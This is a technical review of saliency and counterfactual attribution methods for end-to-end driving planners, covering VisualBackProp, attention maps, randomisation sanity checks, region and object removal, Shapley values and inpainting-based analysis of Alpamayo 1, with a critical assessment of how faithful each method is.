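where $c$ is a constant, $\gamma(X)$ is the pixel's own value, $P$ runs over the paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and $a_e$ is the activation at each step. The paper's full measure of a pixel's contribution also multiplies in the learned weight of each connection. VisualBackProp omits the weights to save time, so a connection that suppresses later activity counts the same as one that strengthens it.

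The formula also has no explanation target, because the calculation stops at the last convolutional layer, before the network produces an output. This may seem a minor limitation for PilotNet, which outputs only a steering command, but for a planner the method gives the same map whether someone asks about braking, swerving or the final waypoint.

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to PilotNet. The maps highlighted lane lines, the lower edges of cars and grass at the roadside, but not the nearly horizontal line of a crosswalk. The researchers also tested whether these regions controlled the steering, which was unusual at the time. They selected the pixels above a brightness threshold, added a 30-pixel margin around them, and shifted only that part of the image sideways. Over 200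 images, the median change in steering was nearly as large as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

This is evidence that the highlighted regions mattered. It is weaker evidence for the method, because some of the effect may have come from pixels in the wide margin that the map did not highlight, and because the method was not compared with a simpler rule. Shifting every strong edge in the lower half of the image might have changed the steering as much.

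Other researchers applied VisualBackProp to their own steering networks. *Deep Steering* (2017) found lane markings, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley in its maps. *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020) produced separate maps for a camera and a laser scanner, and the laser map showed the right lane line and the road shoulders. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) modified the method for a self-driving wheelchair and obtained a sharper region around a stop sign. It considers this an improvement because the map is clearer and its contents look natural, but these criteria assess plausibility rather than faithfulness.

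### Why attention weights can mislead

An attention map shows weights that the model itself uses to make its prediction. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a steering network that divides each image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and describes each cell with 64 features. At every time step, the network computes a weight $\alpha_i$ for each cell and passes on the weighted features $\alpha_i x_i$. The 200 weights add up to 1 and can be drawn over the image as a heat map. Adding attention did not make the steering noticeably worse. On highway and city driving data from Comma.ai, the mean error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees for a comparable network without it.

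To test the heat map, Kim and Canny sampled 500 points in proportion to the attention, grouped them into blobs, blacked out each blob in the input image and ran the network again. They found that 62 per cent of the blobs were spurious on the Comma.ai recordings and 58 per cent on a second set of highway recordings. According to the method section, the test checked for a loss of accuracy, so a blob that altered the steering without making it less accurate could also have counted as spurious.

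Their explanation is that attention selects what may be relevant and leaves the final decision to later layers. The network attends to roadside bushes because road signs often stand there, even when there is no sign. Suppose a bush has an attention weight of 0.7 and a lane line 0.3, both with features of size 1, and the later layers multiply the bush's input by 0.1 and the lane line's by 2. The bush then contributes 0.07 to the steering and the lane line 0.6. The heat map shows the bush as more than twice as important as the lane line, although its effect is about a ninth as large.

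In current planners, attention weight is even less closely tied to influence. Information spreads between cells before the planner applies attention, so the features stored for a stretch of empty road may describe the car next to it. A planner may also have many layers of attention, and a map of one layer leaves out the rest. Yang and colleagues object similarly to a monitoring method that warns of unreliable driving when the attention map becomes too scattered. They argue that in planners with several components, attention may have little connection to the parts of the image the decision depends on.

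### Randomising the network

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on trained image classifiers. They randomized the weights one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared the saliency map after each step with the original.

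Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the researchers randomised the network. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, so anyone judging by eye would have missed the change.

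In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They compare the failed methods to an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training and produces output much like a saliency map.

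Both tests can be applied to a planner. The randomisation test starts with the layers that turn image features into a trajectory. The shuffling test shuffles the recorded trajectories instead of labels. If the planner also receives ego motion, it makes sense to swap trajectories only between scenes with similar past motion. This breaks the link between the trajectories and the images but mostly preserves their link with ego motion.

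VisualBackProp uses only the convolutional layers, and PilotNet has three more layers after them. Replacing the weights in those three layers with random numbers would make the car steer at random but leave the map unchanged. The wheelchair study's second modification appears to address this by bringing fully connected layers into the calculation, and it reduced the emphasis on a shelf that had filled much of the earlier map. The shifting experiment still shows that the highlighted regions mattered in the trained network, but VisualBackProp could not help an engineer find a fault in the layers that convert features into steering.

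*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the two randomisation tests to object detectors, whose output includes box coordinates and so is closer to a trajectory than a single label is. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how much a failed test shows about a method. It put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the answer and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The outcome of the randomisation test therefore depends on the images as well as the method, since almost any map will outline a single object on a plain background.

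Road scenes contain many objects, so the design with two objects suits planners. A researcher could train one planner in a simulator where only traffic lights determine the speed, and another where only the lead car does. The researcher could then check whether a saliency method distinguishes the two planners on the same images.

### Changing the scene instead of the network

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a saliency map even when it correctly shows where the network is sensitive. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined this problem in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, using networks that play Atari games. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about the behaviour of such agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three of these claims were supported by any further experiment.

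Atrey and colleagues then ran experiments with a version of the games in which they could alter the state directly. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known strategy is to open a tunnel and send the ball behind the wall. Saliency maps light up at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims for it. The researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, including the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright spot should have moved with it. Instead, the spot became fainter or stronger depending on the tunnel's position.

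In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent played worse in every case, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Over 1,000 frames, there was no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although closer enemies had seemed brighter. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

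These results count more against the conclusions people drew from the maps than against the maps themselves. The map of the tunnel may have been correct, if the agent had learned something about bricks in one part of the screen. The score did affect the agent, as the saliency map suggested, but the map did not show how. The experiments used one trained agent per game, so they show that such interpretations can fail but not how often.

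Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim about a saliency map so that an experiment can refute it. The claim should name the salient objects, what the agent has learned to recognise, and the behaviour that results. For a planner, the claim might be that the lead car's brake lights are salient because the planner has learned to recognise braking, and so slows down. In a simulator, a researcher can switch the brake lights off, or put the same car in the next lane with its lights on. If the planned speed does not change in the first case, or drops equally in the second, the claim is wrong. The PilotNet and Kim and Canny experiments are steps towards such tests on driving models, but they changed pixels rather than the scene, so they show that a region mattered but not what the network had recognised there.

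### Covering parts of the image

Region removal does not need access to the planner's internals. The simplest version covers one region of the image at a time. RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) covers many at once. It runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image and scores each pixel by the average result of the masks that left it visible. For a trajectory, the result can be how close the new plan is to the original, so a region scores highly if the plan tends to stay close to the original when that region is visible.

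Whatever fills the covered area of the image may be unlike anything in the planner's training data. Kim and Canny used black, which could look like an obstacle or a hole in the road. Atrey and colleagues object that such an image does not correspond to any possible state of the world, and that the network's response to it may not be well defined.

With a planner, the fill used to cover part of an image can hide an effect as well as create one. Suppose the car brakes for a lead vehicle, and a researcher covers that vehicle with a grey block. If the planner then brakes for the block, the trajectory stays the same and the lead vehicle gets a score of zero. Blurring the vehicle can also hide its effect, because it may still be recognisable.

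Repeating the measurement with several fills helps somewhat, because an effect that appears with grey, blur and noise is less likely to come from the fill. Another check is to place the same patch on road that should not matter. If the planner brakes there too, it is reacting to the patch. A more thorough remedy is to remove the object and paint in a realistic background, which the next section covers.

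### Searching six cameras at once

Covering regions one at a time fails when two of them carry the same information. If a planner brakes whenever it detects either of the lead car's two brake lights, covering either light alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Yang and colleagues avoid this by scoring sets of regions.

They first divide all six camera images into superpixels, small patches of similar colour that tend to follow the outlines of objects. The superpixels from all the cameras go into one pool $V$, so a patch from the rear camera competes directly with one from the front. For any set $S$ of superpixels, let $\tau(S)$ be the trajectory the planner produces when only $S$ is visible, and $\tau$ the original one. The method computes two scores:

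$$F_{\text{suf}}(S) = -\lVert \tau(S) - \tau \rVert_2, \qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S) = \lVert \tau(V \setminus S) - \tau \rVert_2 .$$

The sufficiency score is close to zero when $S$ alone reproduces the plan. The necessity score is high when the plan changes a lot without $S$. $F(S)$ is a weighted sum of the two scores.

Suppose the plan moves by 3 metres when neither brake light is visible and doesn't move when at least one is. With both weights set to 1, the total is −3 for the empty set, 0 for either light alone and 3 for both. Adding either light to the set raises the total by 3, so each light scores 3 instead of 0.

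In the earlier example with a lead car and a cyclist, if nothing else in the images matters and the two effects add up, the distance from the original plan is 3.16 metres without the lead car, 1.22 without the cyclist and 3.39 without either. Adding the lead car to the empty set raises $F$ from −3.39 to 1.94, a gain of 5.33, and adding the cyclist raises it by a further 1.45. By this measure the lead car is nearly four times as important as the cyclist, compared with twice by average displacement. The norm squares the gaps between waypoints before adding them, which gives the large gap at the end of a braking manoeuvre even more influence.

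Finding the best sets exactly would take too long, so the method builds a set greedily, always adding whatever raises $F$ the most. To save time, it first merges neighbouring superpixels into groups and ranks the groups. It then ranks the superpixels inside each group, keeping all the higher-ranked groups visible as context. Each superpixel's attribution is the increase in $F$ from adding it.

A greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least about 63 per cent of the best possible total only if $F$ never falls as regions are added and each region adds less as the set grows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may not meet these conditions. For instance, a traffic light may affect the plan only when the lane it controls is also visible, so the light adds more once the set includes that lane.

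The sufficiency score also makes the fill problem worse. Early in the search, the score depends on the planner's output when only a handful of patches are visible and a baseline value, which the paper does not specify, fills the rest of all six images. No planner has trained on such images, so its response to them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the road.

### The number of planner runs

The cost of region removal depends on how many sets of regions the method tries. Suppose each of the six images has 50 superpixels, 300 in total. Covering them one at a time takes 300 runs. A full greedy search tries 300 candidates for the first place, 299 for the second, and so on:

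$$300 + 299 + \dots + 1 = \frac{300 \times 301}{2} = 45{,}150 \text{ sets}.$$

Each set needs one run with only that set visible and one with only that set covered, which makes 90,300 runs. At a tenth of a second per run, explaining one moment of driving takes two and a half hours.

With 30 groups of 10 superpixels, ranking the groups takes $30 \times 31 / 2 = 465$ sets, and ranking the superpixels within every group takes another $30 \times 55 = 1{,}650$. The total is 2,115 sets. At two runs per set, that is 4,230 runs, which take about seven minutes. A diffusion planner that needs 16 samples per run to average out the noise would take nearly two hours. RISE needs one run per mask, regardless of the number of regions, but its map is noisy if it uses too few masks.

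Yang and colleagues measured a smaller saving than the one in this example. Their search was 3.8 to 5 times as fast as EAGLE, an earlier method that searches individual regions greedily without grouping them. It still took 174 seconds per sample on the fastest planner and 1,270 on the slowest. At the slower rate, explaining 1,000 samples one after another would take almost 15 days. Grad-CAM would need one run and one partial backward pass per sample.

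### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often check a saliency map with deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test covers the image regions one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures how quickly the output changes. An insertion test starts from blank images and uncovers the regions in the same order. For a classifier, both tests track the probability of the original label and report the area under the curve. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

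A trajectory has no such probability, so a distance has to be converted into a score between 0 and 1. One way is

$$q(S) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lVert \tau(S) - \tau \rVert_2}{\lVert \tau(\varnothing) - \tau \rVert_2}\right),$$

where $\tau(\varnothing)$ is the plan for blank images. In the example with the lead car and the cyclist, uncovering the lead car first takes the score from 0 to 0.64 and then to 1, an area of 0.57. Uncovering the cyclist first takes it from 0 to 0.07 and then to 1, an area of 0.28. The test prefers the map that ranks the lead car first. But for someone who asked why the car moved sideways, the map that ranks the cyclist first is the right one. The test should therefore use the same explanation target as the map.

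The score is also unreliable when the plan for blank images is already close to the original plan. This can easily happen on a straight, empty road, where a planner that relies on ego motion may continue as before. The denominator is then tiny, and the score mostly reflects noise.

Yang and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 random nuScenes samples with three planners: UniAD, which appeared earlier; BridgeAD, which uses past predictions and plans; and GenAD, which treats planning as a generative problem. Each table cell gives the insertion area, the deletion area and the time per sample.

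| Method | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.65, 0.42, 320 s | 0.74, 0.34, 1,539 s | 0.59, 0.25, 203 s |
| Coarse-to-fine search | 0.77, 0.21, 268 s | 0.78, 0.15, 1,270 s | 0.78, 0.11, 174 s |
| EAGLE | 0.81, 0.15, 1,289 s | 0.88, 0.15, 6,361 s | 0.84, 0.08, 658 s |

The coarse-to-fine search beat RISE in every comparison and came fairly close to EAGLE. But the tests favour it, because they measure almost exactly what it searches for, which is regions that reproduce the plan when visible and disrupt it when covered. They also use the same regions and the same fill. A high score therefore shows that the search found such regions, but not that the planner would respond the same way to a real change in the scene.

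### Can the maps predict bad plans?

The main purpose of the study was to find out whether the shape of a saliency map gives warning of a bad plan. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a planner which depends on a small part of its input is fragile. They reduced each map to three numbers, all computed from the size of the attributions without their sign:

- entropy, which is low when the attribution is concentrated on few pixels across all six images;
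- spatial variance, which is low when it is concentrated in one place within each image;
- the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, which is 0 when all six cameras have equal shares and 0.83 when one camera has everything.

They then tested how well these numbers predicted the average displacement between the plan and the human driver's path, and predicted collisions, on the nuScenes validation scenes. A predicted collision means that the planned position of the ego vehicle overlapped with another object at some waypoint. For collisions they report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

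The rank correlation between map statistics and displacement error was about 0.30 on all three planners. This is weak, as the ranking by map statistics accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in the ranking by error. The results for collisions were stronger.

| AUROC for predicted collisions | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Spatial variance alone | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
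| Gini coefficient alone | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All three statistics | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Number and layout of objects | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Ten other facts about the scene | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| All three statistics, from RISE maps | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The signal also predicted risk on new scenes. When the researchers fitted the prediction on 80 per cent of the scenes and tested it on the rest, the AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.78. If an engineer used the displacement prediction to flag the riskiest tenth of the samples, about 40 per cent of those flagged would be among the actual worst tenth, compared with 10 per cent for a random selection.

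Crowding does not explain the result. A crowded scene could produce both an unusual map and a collision, but the number and layout of visible objects gave an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64. The ten other facts, which include the ego vehicle's speed and the number of objects within five metres, predict collisions better, reaching about 0.70 on BridgeAD and UniAD without any saliency map. On UniAD they also predict displacement better than the maps do, with a correlation of 0.41 against 0.30, almost entirely because of ego speed. Adding the map statistics still improves the prediction in both cases, so the maps contain some information of their own, but less than the comparison with object counts suggests.

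The most informative statistic differs by planner. Entropy works best for BridgeAD and UniAD, and spatial variance works best for GenAD, although with RISE maps the Gini coefficient is best for GenAD. An engineer with a new planner would therefore have to refit the prediction using cases where the planner is known to have failed. The signs of the published figures are aligned so that higher always means riskier. As a result, the figures don't show whether narrow or widely spread maps go with bad plans, and they don't confirm the theory that a narrow focus is dangerous.

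A useful warning also does not prove that the maps are faithful. RISE averaged 0.67 across the three planners, and its best result for collisions came on GenAD, where its insertion score was lowest. These figures are highly uncertain, but they provide no evidence that better explanations make better predictions.

All of these tests were open-loop, so every predicted "collision" involves a road user who could not react to the plan. Whether the statistics would predict crashes in closed-loop driving is unknown, and testing this would take a long time because the search needs several minutes per sample.

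## Removing one road user at a time

A saliency map can show that a planner responds to pedestrians without showing which one. If one person is crossing the road and another stands on the pavement behind her, a bright patch may cover both, and an engineer cannot tell whether the planner is braking for the one crossing. Goldshmidt (2025) raises this objection to RISE and similar methods in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, and scores whole objects instead. This also takes fewer runs of the model, because a street scene might contain 15 objects but hundreds of superpixels.

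Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared object maps with pixel maps on three networks that judge whether a car can accelerate, steer left or steer right. In a deletion test, covering the highest-ranked objects changed the judgements more than covering an equal area of the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or plain gradients, although the margin over the best pixel method was small for two of the networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this test favours object maps, because their method also scores objects by covering them. Five people with driving licences rated how convincing the maps were, giving the object maps 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5 and the pixel maps 2.7 to 3.4.

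### Several reasons to stop

Whole objects can be redundant, just like the lead car's two brake lights. Panda and colleagues, whose study of a VLA planner comes later in this section, mention a person on a crosswalk and two red lights, each a reason to stop. Suppose a planner stops if any of the three is present. Removing only one doesn't change its decision, so each scores zero, even though the planner stops only because of these three.

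The Shapley value, which averages each object's effect over every order of entry into the scene, avoids this. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ objects and $v(S)$ the explanation target when only the objects in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of object $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

In the example, $v(S)$ is 1 if the car stops and 0 if it drives on. The first object to enter changes the value from 0 to 1, and the others don't change it. The three objects can enter in six orders, and each object comes first in two of them, so each gets a score of one third. The scores always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference in value between the full scene and the empty one.

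Equal shares can also hide how objects combine to affect a planner's decision. For example, a red light and a waiting car can receive equal shares whether the planner stops when it detects either one or only when it detects both.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one object from the full scene | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of adding one object to an empty scene | 1 | 0 |
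| Shapley value of each object | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are identical, although the planners behave differently whenever only one object is present. Reporting the effect of removing each object on its own, along with the Shapley values, distinguishes the planners.

An exact calculation needs a planner run for every combination of objects, which is 8 runs for 3 objects and 32,768 for 15. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders in which the objects can be removed. With 15 objects, 20 random orders take about 300 runs. If the planner needs 16 samples per run to average out its noise, explaining one moment takes about 4,800 trajectories.

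### Deleting road users from a list

When a planner or forecaster receives a list of road users, removing one means deleting its entry. An early use of this was to save computing power. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 method by Refaat and colleagues that runs a planner in simulation with and without each road user and ranks road users by how much the plan changes. Roelofs and colleagues object that this method misses redundant road users, such as two pedestrians who both block the car's path.

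Makansi and colleagues used Shapley values and found that neighbours contribute little to a forecast's accuracy. The forecasting models they studied represent a scene as a graph that links each neighbour to the person or vehicle whose path the model is predicting, so cutting a link removes that neighbour. For each scene, Makansi and colleagues took the highest Shapley value among the neighbours, then averaged these values over scenes. Taking the highest value tends to overstate the neighbours' influence, yet the average was close to zero on three standard datasets, including nuScenes. A random road user copied in from another scene or moment scored about the same as the real neighbours.

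To check that the method could detect interaction at all, the researchers repeated the analysis on recordings of basketball games. Real neighbours scored much higher than random ones there. Removing every neighbour raised the error of one forecaster, Trajectron++, by 36 per cent on the basketball data and made no difference on nuScenes. The low scores on road data reflect what the forecasters had learned to use and don't show that drivers and pedestrians ignore each other.

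Roelofs and colleagues had five people watch each 20-second recording from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every road user that might influence a human driver. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. On average, 13 per cent were relevant, and the researchers deleted all the others. If the labels are right, the human driver would have taken the same path without the deleted road users, so a good model's forecast should not change.

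They tested several versions of three forecasters, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, on predicting the path of the recording car, which makes the task similar to planning. Each model outputs six trajectories. The error, called minADE, is the average displacement between the recorded path and the closest of the six. For MultiPath++, deleting the irrelevant road users raised the average error only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the error in individual scenes rose or fell by 0.141 metres on average, and across all the models this change was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error.

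The models distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users to some extent. When the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, the error changed by an average of 0.145 metres for relevant road users and 0.051 metres for irrelevant ones. Less intuitively, deleting the relevant road users reduced MultiPath++'s error in 42.7 per cent of cases, and deleting stationary road users reduced it in 51.0 per cent.

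Deleting a road user's entry requires no replacement values, but it can still produce a scene unlike the training data. After the deletions, some forecasts turned right in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models use parked cars to infer where the road is, despite also receiving a map. Training one model with stationary road users randomly left out reduced the average change in error after deletion from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. A researcher could retrain a model this way to make scenes with deletions more like its training data, but would then be explaining the retrained model instead of the original.

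### Covering objects in an image

Removing an object from an image means deciding what to put in its place. Goldshmidt's method, PixelSHAP, uses one network to find the objects and another to outline them. It then covers different combinations of objects and asks a vision-language model the same question each time. Because the model answers in text, PixelSHAP explains how similar each new answer is to the original. An embedding model turns both answers into vectors to compute this similarity.

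Goldshmidt tested three ways to cover an object. A mask with the object's exact outline leaves a silhouette, from which the model may still recognise a pedestrian. A rectangle hides the silhouette but may also cover part of a neighbouring object. The third method uses a rectangle but leaves any neighbouring objects inside it visible. The plain rectangle changed the model's answers most, but it was usually worse at identifying the right object, because some of the change came from hiding the neighbours.

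*Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025) applied PixelSHAP to 250 driving images. For each image, annotators picked an object at random and wrote a question that required attention to it, such as which vehicle posed the greatest safety concern. The table gives the percentage of images in which PixelSHAP scored that object highest. Always choosing the largest object would be correct for 38.4% of images.

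| Model | Exact outline | Rectangle | Rectangle with neighbours uncovered | RISE applied to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | 55.7 | 63.8 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1 | 59.4 | 64.7 | 47.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 48.2 | 45.6 | 48.9 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 56.1 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 44.8 |

These figures measure agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a model relies on a nearby crosswalk sign to answer a question about a pedestrian, a faithful explanation would identify the sign, but the test would count that as wrong. LLaVA's low scores could therefore come from a poor explanation method or from the model relying on the wrong objects.

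PixelSHAP may also miss redundant objects. Goldshmidt begins by removing one object at a time and cites earlier work on text prompts, where scores from single removals had a 92 per cent correlation with exact Shapley values. The traffic paper reports two to three model calls per object, so for 12 objects the method tries at most 36 of the 4,096 possible combinations. In the scene with three reasons to stop, removing any one object scores zero, so a high average correlation is little help there.

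A text answer is also a coarse target for a planner. Panda and colleagues point out that the text may stay the same while the trajectory changes. For example, "Yield to the pedestrian" describes both a plan that stops five metres short of her and one that stops one metre short.

### Painting in a background

Inpainting is a more realistic way to remove an object. An image generator fills the gap with plausible road, pavement or buildings, which avoids grey blocks and silhouettes. However, the generator has to invent whatever the object was hiding, and larger objects require more invention. A bus, for example, may have hidden an empty lane or a queue of cars. If the planner speeds up once the bus is removed, part of the effect may come from the invented background.

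An edited image can also still show the effects of the removed object. Suppose a pedestrian steps out, the car ahead brakes for her, and the planner brakes too. If a researcher removes only the pedestrian, the brake lights ahead stay on and the plan may not change. Deleting her from an object list has the same problem. An unchanged plan correctly shows that her own appearance had no further effect on the planner, but it doesn't show what the planner would have done if she had never been there.

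*VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes a video editor designed for that second kind of removal. A vision-language model first marks the parts of the scene that the removed object affected, and a video generator then redraws them. If a user removes the middle of a row of falling dominoes, the later ones stay standing. In a study, 25 participants chose VOID's video from seven options 64.8 per cent of the time, and the runner-up's 18.4 per cent. But they judged whether the videos looked right, not whether a planner would respond to them as it would to a real scene. If a researcher used such a tool on traffic, the explanation would also depend on the editor's prediction of how other drivers behave.

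### Objects that changed Alpamayo 1's plan

Panda and colleagues used inpainting to analyze Alpamayo 1, the NVIDIA planner that the *Alpamayo-R1* paper describes, in a method they call Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA). They took the front-camera image with the most detected objects from each of 210 nuScenes scenes. Each image had 6 to 32 detected objects. A detector found the objects, a segmentation model outlined them, and Google's Gemini image editor replaced them one at a time. This produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

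The score of object $i$ is the average displacement between the planner's mean trajectories with and without the object,

$$\mathrm{AD}_i = \mathrm{ADE}(\bar{\tau}_{\setminus i},\, \bar{\tau}),$$

where $\bar{\tau}$ is the mean trajectory for the original image and $\bar{\tau}_{\setminus i}$ the mean without the object. As with the obstacle that a car can pass on either side, averaging may hide an effect. Panda and colleagues repeated the procedure with three random seeds and ranked the objects in each scene.

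| Class | Objects | Mean shift | Middle half of shifts | Share ranked first in their scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 0.09–0.76 m | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 0.12–1.00 m | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 0.09–0.70 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 0.07–0.62 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 0.06–0.64 m | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m | 0.06–0.57 m | 3.6% |
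| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.05–0.39 m | 5.0% |

If every object had the same chance of ranking first, the share would be 6.9 per cent. Buses and trucks are well above this, people and traffic lights slightly above, and cars below. The high average for fire hydrants comes from only 17 examples. Most removals had little effect, but a few had very large effects, up to 7.8 metres for one car.

Size explains part of the pattern. The top-ranked object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, the second 13,932, and objects below fifth place fewer than 5,000. A large vehicle is often close and so matters more to a driver, but removing it also changes more of the image. A useful control would be to inpaint equally large areas without objects, such as a stretch of wall, and measure how far the plan shifts. Size is a weaker explanation for traffic lights, which are small, yet removing them shifted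 the plan more than removing cars did. Removing a red light shifted the plan by 0.76 metres on average and removing a green one by 0.23, as one would expect if a red light is a reason to stop and a green one leaves the plan unchanged. However, the researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

Some of the rankings look wrong. In one scene, a tennis racket was the most influential object. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the road, and a traffic light facing away from the camera ranked above the car directly ahead. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the scene as a whole, combining several cues that point to the same action. Their method cannot test this because it never removes more than one object at a time.

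The input was also unusual. Alpamayo 1 normally receives images from several cameras over several moments, but the researchers gave it a single still from the front camera and set every other camera to zero. Blank images are as unlike the planner's usual input as the grey patches that inpainting was meant to avoid. The planner also cannot detect from one still whether a pedestrian is walking towards the road or away from it, which might explain why one who had already crossed ranked so high. The results may therefore not hold in normal use. Repeating some of the removals with all cameras and frames would test this, but the editor would have to remove each object consistently from every image.

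### Sampling noise or influence?

The rankings changed considerably between seeds. Only 5.7 per cent of objects kept their exact rank, and 39.7 per cent of top-three objects stayed in the top three. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 14.6 per cent, but its table lists that as the share of top-three objects that kept their exact rank.) If 15 objects were ranked at random, about 0.4 per cent would keep the same rank in all three runs, and 4 per cent of the top three would stay in the top three. The rankings are therefore better than chance, but a single run is a poor guide to which object mattered most.

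Panda and colleagues take the instability as a sign that the model rarely depends on a single object. The images were the same for every seed, though, so the changes in rank come from the model's random sampling. Objects with almost no influence will swap ranks whenever the noise is larger than the differences between them, even if the planner depends entirely on one other object.

The paper does not report how far the mean trajectory moves between two runs on the same image, which is needed to separate noise from influence, or how many samples it averaged. The missing distance could be large. If the samples at a waypoint scatter with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each direction, and each mean uses $K$ samples, the expected distance between two independent means is

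$$\sigma\sqrt{\pi / K}.$$

With a scatter of 1 metre and 16 samples, that is 0.44 metres, more than the average shift for cars. Using the same seed for both images may not remove the noise, because a small change in the image can still change the sampled text and therefore the trajectory.

The noise must be smaller than this in many scenes, because a quarter of car removals moved the plan by 5 centimetres or less. It is probably largest where the planner has several options, such as at a junction. Every object there would get a high score, and classes that often appear at junctions would seem influential. Researchers would have to measure the noise in each scene.

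The same measurement would help interpret another of the study's findings. In 70.5 per cent of scenes, at least one object's shift was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average, and the top object's shift was on average 2.43 standard deviations above. But the largest of 15 random draws from an exponential distribution, a simple model of skewed noise, is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A gap this large can therefore appear even when no object in the scene matters more than the rest.

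Noise may also explain the most surprising figure in the paper. For 49.3 per cent of the 2,975 objects in this comparison, removing the object brought the best sample closer to the human driver's path. If removal only reshuffled the samples, about half of the removals would do this by chance. Among the quarter of objects with the largest shifts, the size of the shift had almost no correlation with the change in accuracy (0.03). Panda and colleagues instead take the 49.3 per cent figure as evidence that the model does not simply follow the object most relevant to safety.

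Some cases are harder to attribute to chance. In one scene, removing one car reduced the error by 2.49 metres and removing another reduced it by 1.90 metres, so the model may have relied on them too heavily. Roelofs and colleagues found similar percentages without inpainting, so inpainting is not needed to produce such improvements. Another possible cause is a wrong turn in the plan, since any removal that happens to prevent it will reduce the error, whatever the object was.

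### Following a removal through the network

Panda and colleagues also compared the planner's internal activity for the original and edited images. Alpamayo 1 has a vision encoder that turns the image into features, a language model that processes them, and a trajectory expert that produces the motion. At each stage, the researchers measured the change in activity as 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 when two activity vectors point in the same direction and increases as their directions diverge.

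In the language model, the two versions stayed almost the same through the first 15 layers, then diverged for some classes. By the last layer, the change at the removed object's position was about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, but near zero for cars and bicycles. For buses, the change was larger across the rest of the image than at the bus's position. Panda and colleagues suggest that the model reinterprets the surroundings when a large vehicle disappears, although background generated by the image editor could have a similar effect.

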